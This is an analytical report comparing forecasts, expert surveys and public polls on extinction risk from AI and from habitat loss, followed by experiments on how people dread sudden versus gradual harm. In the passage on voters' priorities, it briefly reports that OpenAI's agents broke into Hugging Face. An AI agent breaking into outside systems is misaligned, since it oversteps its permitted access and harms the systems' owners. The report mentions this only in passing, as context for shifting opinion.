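By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-range. It reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

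| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Although the experts were closer on these results, the rest of the scoring doesn't support trusting their extinction forecasts more than the superforecasters'.

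Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million that superforecasters had expected and the 0.60 million that experts had. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would explain why their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

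Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's. That is a good reason to prefer the tournament's medians to one person's table, at least for short-range questions.

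The most important result for the extinction estimates is that forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no relationship with how worried they were about long-term risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability, which gives them a reason to reconsider how soon powerful systems will arrive. That error is much weaker evidence about whether those systems would kill anyone, the question on which the two groups disagreed most.

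Reciprocal scoring, the other way to look for the more trustworthy forecasters, favours the sceptics. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar notes, they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts, so they may know each other's opinions without knowing more about the future.

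### Surveys of AI researchers

Most estimates of the danger from AI come from surveys, which are quicker than months-long tournaments and reach more people. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome from AI.

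Roughly four or five in ten of the researchers thought the chance of disaster was 10% or more, and the others gave a lower number. People sometimes misread this kind of result as meaning that researchers think there is a 40% or 50% chance of disaster. Disaster here includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the figure for extinction alone could be lower.

Surveys like this record people's beliefs but not their reasons for them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons by asking 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people would be able to control, while others expected advanced systems to behave more like independent agents.

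| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
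| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

Since 77% of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could hold both opinions by thinking that a 1% chance of catastrophe was worth a career's work but that newspaper stories exaggerated it. The 77% figure therefore doesn't measure how likely these experts thought a catastrophe was, and Field didn't ask them for a probability.

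Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of the experts knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the argument that machines with different goals would still seek power. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts.

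Knowledge might well change people's minds, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation was also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence explaining only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks were overstated. Field also asked the participants to read a short passage, which for most was a warning about AI or other technology, and found no clear change in their views. They read only a few pages, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

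The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety professionally, and many of those came from the research fellowship through which Field ran the survey.

### Estimates since 2025

Field warns that surveys of AI experts can go out of date within a few years because the technology changes quickly. FRI ran its tournament before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had not seen most of what people now call AI. When FRI contacted a few of them again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds. By contrast, the forecasting site Metaculus raised its estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten.

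The figures most people have heard recently come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares this with other well-known estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

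These numbers are similar, but the events may be very different, since Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. As Axios reports them, Hubinger's estimate has a ten-year deadline and Hinton's has none, which makes Hubinger's much more alarming. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year. Hubinger's annual figure would then be more than 25 times theirs, although 10% is only about three times 3%.

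Critics accused Hubinger of spreading fear as marketing, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios points out that leading AI researchers had been saying similar things for years. Even if they are all sincere, they are a handful of famous people whom journalists quote partly because their estimates are frightening, so their average is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field.

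### Why slow harm doesn't count as a catastrophe

FRI's definition of a catastrophe excludes most of what people mean by gradual harm. It requires 10% of people to die within five years, which is 800 million of the eight billion now alive, or about 160 million a year. Habitat loss could kill that many only if food supplies suddenly collapsed in much of the world.

Air pollution shows how much a five-year limit can miss. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. If people went on dying at that rate from 2022 to 2100, the total would be

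10.2 million × 78 ≈ 796 million deaths,

which is almost exactly 10% of the people alive today. But in any five years it would be only 51 million, or about 0.6%. The deaths would never qualify as a catastrophe, however long they continued. Habitat loss is a different problem, but any deaths it caused at a steady rate would be left out in the same way.

The time limit would also exclude some of the worst events in history. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but both took decades. A short limit is practical, though, because it would be hard to decide which deaths over a whole century belonged to one disaster. It suits questions about nuclear war or a machine takeover much better than questions about forest loss.

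The tournament's extinction forecasts have no five-year limit, but their last deadline is 2100. If the Amazon collapsed on the UK government's timetable, much of the harm would come after that date.

### The missing estimate for habitat loss

The tournament's published forecasts of catastrophe and extinction cover AI, nuclear weapons, disease, non-human causes and all causes together, but there is no separate forecast for climate change or ecological damage. FRI did ask about the climate, but the questions it has described are about things like global temperature, the cost of hydrogen and the share of electricity from wind and solar power.

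One could try to estimate the missing figure by subtraction. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, and their median for all causes was 1%. The remaining 0.53% is more than they gave AI. If ecological collapse accounted for most of that remainder, they would have ranked collapse above AI.

But the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. Imagine three forecasters who each give a 1% chance of extinction, one entirely from AI, one from nuclear war and one from disease. Two of the three give each cause zero, so the median for every cause is zero, while the median for the total is 1%. Subtraction would leave 1% for a fourth cause that none of them believed in. The participants also forecast the total separately, and FRI didn't ask about disease until the survey afterwards. The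 remaining 0.53% might include some fear of ecological collapse, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

Good Judgment (2022), a company that sells forecasts, asked a different group of superforecasters directly about climate change. They gave a 1% chance that it would be a necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. Most of them saw no way for it to eliminate the species, but some thought it could kill billions of people.

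That 1% is higher than the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, and equal to their figure for every cause combined. This does not mean that superforecasters fear climate change more than AI, because the 1% covers any extinction in which climate change is a "necessary" cause, meaning one without which the extinction would not have happened. If droughts led to a nuclear war that killed everyone, climate change would count, but a list that gave each disaster a single cause might include the war only as nuclear extinction. The forecasters considered conflict a prominent part of the danger.

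This wording is closer to Kemp's view of extinction, in which several dangers combine, and it would suit habitat loss well. FRI could ask the same people how likely AI and habitat loss are each to be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The answers would still be guesses about an unprecedented event, but both would concern the same event and come from people with the same general outlook.

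The table shows how far the existing estimates are from such a comparison.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Climate change | Habitat loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | No separate estimate |
| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Tournament AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | No estimate | No estimate |
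| Good Judgment | Human extinction by 2100 that would not have happened without the cause | No estimate | 1% | No estimate |

The lack of probability estimates for human extinction from habitat loss does not mean the probability is zero. Estimates may be missing partly because specialists consider this outcome too unlikely to study, as Kareiva and Carranza's conclusions would suggest. But Kemp notes that neither IPBES nor its climate counterpart, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, directly addresses global catastrophe. Ecologists have mostly measured species numbers and habitat area, whereas people who worry about AI have spent years estimating the probability of the outcomes they fear most.

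The closest thing to an official probability for ecological collapse is the UK government's figure of roughly 40–50% for the Amazon and several other ecosystems. Although this is higher than the AI experts' 3%, it doesn't show that nature is the greater danger, because it is the chance that a forest starts turning into grassland, while the 3% is the chance that almost everyone dies.

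## Surveys that ask specialists and the public to rank threats

Rankings are easier to collect than probabilities. Someone who has no idea whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or 0.01% may feel sure that nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone. Pollsters and other organisations have therefore asked thousands of people to rank threats to humanity, and several of their lists include both AI and some kind of damage to nature. The results depend so much on the wording that the same people can rank AI above damage to nature in one answer and below it in the next.

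### Specialists given one list

The most direct comparison comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum, best known for its annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed people in its network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of the responses. It calls the respondents experts, but 38% worked in business and only 24% in academia, so many of them are probably not experts in ecology or AI.

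Respondents all saw the same list of 33 risks, including "biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse" and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". They chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. In a separate question, 1,105 of them scored the severity of the risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

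| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st (1% chose it) | 26th | 2nd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4% chose it) | 30th | 5th |

Biodiversity loss ranked above AI for severity over both periods, and over ten years only extreme weather ranked higher. But when respondents could choose only one risk for 2026, more chose AI than biodiversity loss. These answers are compatible, because a slow problem can do great damage over a decade without causing a crisis in any one year. The claim that experts fear the collapse of nature more than AI is therefore true only of the severity question.

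Neither question is about extinction. The World Economic Forum defined severity by the effects on populations, the economy or "environmental resources", so someone could rate the loss of a rainforest a 7 without expecting it to kill anybody. The AI entry is just as broad, so a respondent who expected mass unemployment might score AI as highly as one who expected a machine takeover.

The scale also has a ceiling. Suppose half the respondents thought AI might kill everyone and gave it a 7, while the other half expected moderate harm and gave it a 4. Its average would be 5.5. If everyone gave biodiversity loss a 6, expecting serious but survivable damage, it would rank above AI even though nobody thought it could cause extinction. (These numbers are invented.)

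The scores probably mix how bad a risk is with how soon people expect it. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked only 30th in the two-year outlook because respondents considered its dangers distant, or counted them under other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Between the two-year and ten-year rankings, AI climbed more places than any other risk, while biodiversity loss had the largest increase in average score.

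Biodiversity loss had also fallen from 21st to 26th in the two-year ranking since the previous year's survey. The two-year severity scores of all the environmental risks fell too, so the drop wasn't only due to other risks rising. Nothing in the records of forests and species suggests that nature had become safer. But the news had changed, and "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes tariffs and sanctions, rose eight places to first after a year of uncertainty about trade. Biodiversity loss stayed second in the ten-year ranking, so respondents still seem to consider it a serious threat, but a less immediate one.

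The survey's question about the general outlook comes closest to asking about catastrophe. Nearly three quarters of respondents expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" decade for the environment, terms the Forum explained as an elevated or looming risk of global catastrophes. But the answer options did not specify how many deaths would count as a global catastrophe, and other researchers' thresholds range from 10 million to two billion.

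An older poll asked Nobel laureates what was most likely to end humanity. According to JOE (2017), a British news and entertainment site, 18 of them (34%) named population rise or environmental degradation, 12 (23%) named nuclear war, and two (4%) named AI, fewer than the number who named ignorant leaders.

The poll was tiny: the counts add up to 52, so one more vote for AI would have raised its share to about 6%. The winning answer also combined two worries, so laureates who feared overcrowding and those who feared the loss of forests both counted towards the 34%. The laureates answered in 2017, before most of the progress that has since alarmed many AI researchers. The poll shows that they worried much more about population and the environment than about AI at the time, but they were not necessarily specialists in human extinction.

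### What the public expects

Polls of the public have larger samples and often mention extinction explicitly. The polling company YouGov has tracked British opinion on the subject since 2016. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults to choose from a list up to three things that they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction". The table compares that survey with the one from 2023.

| Cause | January 2022 | 2023 |
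|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43% | 55% |
| Climate change | 42% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 30% | 29% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 25% | 20% |
| The bees dying out | 16% | 17% |
| Robots or AI | 7% | 17% |

(The 7% for AI is from February 2022.)

The closest option to habitat loss on YouGov's list is the loss of bees. In early 2022, more than twice as many people chose it as chose AI, but a year later the two were level. The loss of bees is a poor substitute for habitat loss, since bees also die from other causes and are only one group of insects, but the list offers no more direct comparison between AI and the loss of wild species.

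These answers change quickly with the news. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other causes hardly changed. The share choosing AI was 5% in 2016 and did not rise much until 2023, when, as YouGov notes, newspapers were full of sensational claims about it. People may have been responding sensibly, since the danger of nuclear war probably did increase in 2022 and AI was improving. But habitat loss seldom makes news the way the start of a war does, because farmers clear roughly as much forest one year as the next.

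Nuclear war has stayed at the top. By January 2025 about two thirds of Britons chose it, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The sample was 2,225 adults, according to Clive Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (2025), an entry in a database of British polls. Americans had similar priorities that August, when YouGov surveyed 1,128 of them for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

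The question has no deadline, and YouGov found that 47% of Britons thought humanity would last at least another 1,000 years or never die out. Someone can therefore choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and still think it unlikely to kill everyone.

In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. Pandemics got 8% and AI got 4%, the lowest share of the five specific threats, which also included asteroids. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, while Republicans were more likely to choose nuclear war. Only 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI.

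In the think tank's later study, *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults, without giving them a list, to write down three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked them by hand. Climate change was the most common answer, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. Only 9% named AI, about the same as natural disasters.

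Respondents to this survey could have written "deforestation" or "the loss of wildlife", but Elsey and Moss had no separate category for either and would probably have counted such answers under "environment/pollution". Adding that category to climate change raised the total only from 58% to 65%, so about 7% of people named some other environmental problem without also naming climate change. Habitat loss can account for only part of that 7%. More people may have named it alongside climate change, but there is little sign that the British public spontaneously connects habitat loss with human extinction.

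### Why AI's share varies so much

The percentage of people who seem worried about extinction from AI varies more than tenfold with the type of question.

| Type of question | Country and year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the single most likely cause from a list | US, 2023 | 4% |
| Write down three causes without a list | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% |
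| Say how concerned you are about each cause | US, 2023 | 46% |

The 4% and 46% figures both come from American polls in April 2023, so differences in nationality or changes in the news cannot explain most of the gap.

A poll question that allows one choice records only each person's top answer. If ten people all rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and AI second, AI gets 0% when each can choose one cause and 100% when each can choose three. AI is probably many people's second or third choice, so the public seems less worried about it in single-choice polls than in three-choice polls.

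An open question records only what people think of themselves. Elsey and Moss found higher shares for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events with their open question than YouGov did with its list, probably in part because nearly all of their respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. AI's share was lower, at 9% compared with 17% on YouGov's list. Nuclear war's share was also lower, but about a third of Elsey and Moss's respondents mentioned war without mentioning nuclear or similar weapons, and some of them may have meant nuclear war. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, and then find it plausible. Others may think of it but worry that writing "robots" would look silly, which is less of a concern when robots are already on the list.

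This comparison is suggestive, but it isn't an experiment, because the surveys took place a year apart and only one was limited to the next 100 years. Someone who expects machines to kill everyone in 300 years could have chosen AI on YouGov's list but not in the other survey.

When respondents can give only a few answers, choosing one threat also leaves less room for others. Elsey and Moss were surprised that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party that had not raised AI in its manifesto, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. This may be because they were much less likely to mention climate change, which left them an answer to use on something else. The limit could also reduce mentions of environmental threats other than climate change. Someone who cares about forests might give climate change as their one environmental answer and use the other two on war and disease.

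People who rate each threat separately don't have to choose between them. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of extinction. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* reports that 46% were concerned or very concerned about AI. The organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, had expected a lower figure.

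The 46% may be too high, because YouGov found that people were more likely to say they were concerned about extinction when the question mentioned a possible cause. This makes little logical sense, since extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes combined. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People can picture a killer robot more easily than "extinction", and a vivid picture may seem more probable.

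The categories matter as much as the number of choices. Climate change was the most common single category in Elsey and Moss's survey, but when they combined war of every kind with weapons of mass destruction, the new category came first with 75%. In another question, YouGov divided the causes of extinction into broad types, grouping AI with nuclear weapons, and found that 51% of Britons expected an environmental cause. This is weaker evidence of fear for nature than it may seem, because the examples of environmental causes were climate change and an asteroid.

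Because of these effects, it is safest to compare answers to an identical question. The Existential Risk Observatory has run the same survey four times, each time asking about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of this size, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is far too large to be.

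The group treats people who don't mention AI as unaware of the risk. This is too strict, because someone could know the arguments well and still think three other causes are more likely. The group also calls its method rough and says that some participants didn't take every question seriously. The results are better evidence of a rise in how many people think about AI than of how many find the danger credible.

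A disaster's rank also doesn't show how probable people think it is. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier American survey in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is five times the 3% that AI experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, even though Americans usually rank AI well below nuclear war. People may give high numbers to every disaster, so neither the 15% nor the low rank reliably measures how dangerous they think AI is.

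### Believing in a danger without giving it priority

People can think extinction is likely and still rank other issues as more important. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

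Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and put AI among their top two issues. Another quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Most of the 6% who put AI in their top two therefore did not say that extinction was likely. They may have been thinking about jobs or AI's effect on their children's schoolwork.

The result doesn't justify the claim that voters don't care about extinction. They could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably use both choices on more immediate problems. A voter might also think that extinction is likely but centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. And some people will tell a pollster that humanity is doomed without having thought about it much, because agreeing has no consequences for them.

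Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until AI affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He cites the Supreme Court's decision to overturn the right to abortion as a precedent. Polls beforehand showed that the idea was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The AI poll also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so opinion may already have moved.

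An earlier poll, run by Rethink Priorities in 2023, fits this explanation. It found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall predicted worry better than expecting it to cause extinction did. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction and feels easier to do something about.

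Habitat loss is already happening, but it may get low priority for a similar reason, since most clearing takes place in the tropics, far from the people who answer these polls. Voters may seldom name it as a top issue and still think it harmful.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement on AI

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives signed it. In an initial survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

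Researchers then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time about 31% disagreed. The table shows their most common reasons and the percentage of them who gave each one. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
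| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many respondents with other priorities mentioned climate change, which the statement left out. Some objected that other threats were more immediate, and 8% of those who disagreed said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat. Of all the poll responses, these come closest to an explicit argument that harm already happening should take priority over a possible disaster.

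Only about 11% of everyone in the survey made this argument, since the 36% is a share of the people who disagreed. The wording of the statement also encouraged the objection by presenting AI as comparable to two other threats. Someone who rejected the comparison with nuclear war might still have supported stricter rules for AI companies.

Among those who disagreed, younger people were more likely to cite other priorities: 43% of the younger half did, compared with 28% of the older half. The difference is plausible because many of these answers were about climate change and similar causes, but the researchers found it while looking through the data for patterns and recommend checking it in a larger sample.

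People don't always know why they hold an opinion. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds far-fetched, or because of who signed it, and then mention climate change because that sounds like a more respectable reason. Adding climate change to the statement would not have won that person over, and it might have lost the support of people who distrust warnings about the climate.

### How people think the world will end

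Beliefs about what would cause a catastrophe may affect whether people want to prevent it. The social psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues studied this in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and then in a main study of 1,409 people from various religious backgrounds or none. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that about a third of the Americans Billet's team surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetimes.

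The researchers asked how soon the end would come, whether people or a divine or cosmic power would cause it, how much control respondents felt they had, and whether what followed would be good or bad. They also asked about five kinds of global risk. Technological risk included AI and disinformation, and environmental risk included natural disasters and a failure to limit climate change.

People who thought the end was near considered these risks more severe, feared them more and were more willing to support costly action against them. This contradicts the common idea that expecting doom generally makes people give up. The perceived cause also seemed to matter, since people who thought God would end the world to fulfil a prophecy were less willing to take costly or extreme action to prevent risks such as climate change.

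DW also reports that people who saw no shared future were less likely to support policies for the whole community, such as higher taxes to pay for removing carbon from the atmosphere. Others expected a utopia to follow the apocalypse. Billet thinks this belief, together with a sense of having a personal role, can help people tolerate threats that distress everyone else.

These results are correlations, so they can't show that changing someone's mind about the cause would change what they were willing to do. Religious people may differ from others in politics, age or trust in government, and any of these could affect their support for a carbon tax. The distinction between divine and human causes also doesn't separate AI from habitat loss, because people both build AI systems and clear forests. The distinction may still matter to someone who regards the end of nature as God's decision but sees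 a dangerous machine as a company's fault. Testing that would require asking the same person about both threats.

### Voters and AI experts

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that fear of AI is not mostly confined to specialists, though polls that rank AI below nuclear war might give that impression. In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered voters in the United States and 120 AI experts who had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Both groups rated the likelihood (from 0 to 100%) and impact (from negligible to catastrophic) of 18 kinds of harm that advanced AI might cause within "a decade or two", including job losses, terrorism, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction.

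On average, voters thought the harms more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They also gave higher probabilities to the most extreme outcomes, which were extinction, collapse and rule by AI. Both groups, however, considered these outcomes much less likely than economic disruption or a loss of privacy, but worse if they happened.

So the public can fear AI more than AI researchers do and still fear nuclear war more than AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared two groups' opinions of the same danger, while most of the other polls compared one group's opinions of different dangers, so neither kind of result can replace the other.

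Voters were also more likely than experts to want AI development to slow down, while experts were more likely to want it to continue at the same pace or go faster. More than half of each group thought that international treaties and organisations should manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts wanted to leave most of that job to technology companies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters were alarmist. The experts know the technology better, but they build it, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers. Voters have less reason to defend AI but may react more strongly to frightening ideas such as terrorists with autonomous weapons.

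The sample of experts is weak evidence about the whole field, because the researchers emailed 8,000 people and only 120 took part, a response rate of 1.5%. Those who replied may have been more worried about AI than most experts, or more tired of hearing about it. The impact scale stopped at "catastrophic", so a participant who gave a global financial crash the highest score could not rate extinction any higher. The finding that extinction was among the worst outcomes is solid, but the scale can't show how much worse people thought it was than the others.

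No similar study compares ecologists with voters on habitat loss, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked biodiversity loss second over ten years, while the British public seldom mentions any environmental danger other than climate change when asked about extinction. But the Forum's question was about severity and the British one was about human extinction. An ecologist might well rank biodiversity loss near the top for severity and leave it out of a list of possible causes of human extinction.

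### Where habitat loss was not an option

None of these lists included habitat loss by name. The Forum's entry on biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse comes closest, but it also covers losses from pollution, overfishing and a warming climate. The Nobel poll grouped environmental degradation with population growth. YouGov's list included the death of the bees, and the main environmental option in Rethink Priorities' American poll was climate change.

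Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about dangers from AI. Their one environmental scenario was that AI systems would use enough energy to destabilise the climate. It left out the forests and wetlands that people might clear for data centres or power plants. The 2023 statement named pandemics and nuclear war but not the environment, which respondents brought up themselves.

In most of these surveys, a person who thinks deforestation could end humanity would therefore have had to choose the nearest substitute, usually climate change. Only the open questions let people name habitat loss, and those capture only the dangers that come to mind first. AI's share was nearly twice as high on YouGov's list as in the British open question, and habitat loss might gain as much if a pollster listed it.

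## Experiments on how people judge sudden and gradual harm

Polls show how people rank dangers but rarely why. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the number of deaths or the wording of a question, and see whether people answer differently. No experiment seems to have directly compared fear of AI with fear of habitat loss, but several have tested parts of the comparison.

### Dread risk

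A dread risk is a rare event that kills many people at once, such as an earthquake or a terrorist attack. A continuous risk, such as diabetes or air pollution, kills people over a longer period. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) gives the example of one event that kills 100 people and another that kills 10 people a year for ten years. The death toll is the same, but people react much more strongly to the first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. Driving was more dangerous, and more people died on the roads.

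The psychologist Paul Slovic explained such reactions by showing that people judge a danger by more than its death toll. They especially fear dangers that they cannot control and that could be catastrophic. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* adds that people react strongly to dangers that seem involuntary, unfair or unfamiliar. It notes that experts consider nuclear power relatively safe, while other people rate it very risky.

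A machine takeover has most of these features, while clearing a forest is familiar and rarely kills many people at once. Someone might therefore fear AI more than habitat loss even if they expected both to cause the same number of deaths. But people can dread gradual dangers too. *Credible Threat* compared perceptions of the coronavirus pandemic and climate change and found that people saw them as similar in many ways.

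Fear also doesn't keep rising with the number of deaths. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments, most of which asked people to imagine a disaster in their own town or country. In the first four, participants read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Each person saw only one number and rated their fear from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, people who read about 100 deaths rated their fear 1.4 points higher than those who read about 10, but those who read about 1,000 were no more afraid than those who read about 100.

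Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think this is because 100 deaths would be enough to kill a typical person's family, friends and colleagues. When they asked people how many deaths would make them "very afraid", the median answer was 100, and the median size of the participants' social circles was 77. But the size of a person's circle hardly predicted the number they gave. People could tell 100 from 1,000 in other situations. For example, they were more upset by the idea of losing 1,000 euros than 100.

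Two of the first four experiments had only 30 participants each, about ten per death toll, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. Larger experiments with 138 and 254 people showed the same pattern. None of the experiments asked about millions of deaths, but if fear levels off at around 100 deaths, people would be about as frightened of a factory accident as of human extinction. Their fear of AI would then be a poor guide to how many deaths they expect from it.

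### Sudden and slow deaths in simulations

In Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's first four experiments, all the deaths came within a week, so they tested the effect of the death toll, not of speed. Bodemer and colleagues studied speed, but they used computer simulations instead of human participants to find out whether it is a mistake to fear sudden deaths more than the same number spread over a longer time.

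An imaginary population of 40 starts with ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. At each step, everyone moves up one age group, the elderly die, and each young adult has one child. A sudden disaster kills five young adults at the first step. A slow one kills one young adult at each of the first five steps. The table shows the resulting population.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
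|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden disaster | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Slow disaster | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

Both populations fall to 30, but the population in the sudden disaster falls sooner. The gaps between the two populations at each step add up to 20 (4 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1), so people lose 20 more steps of life in the sudden disaster, where one step of life is one person alive for one step.

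Bodemer and colleagues then ran more detailed simulations, including one based on the 2010 US population in which a disaster killed a fifth of an age group either at once or over ten years. The sudden disaster always took more years of life over the next century, especially if the victims were children or young adults. The results were less consistent in a simulated population of 160. When the victims were over 40, the difference was small, and the slow disaster was sometimes worse. Bodemer and colleagues conclude that fearing sudden disasters more is not irrational.

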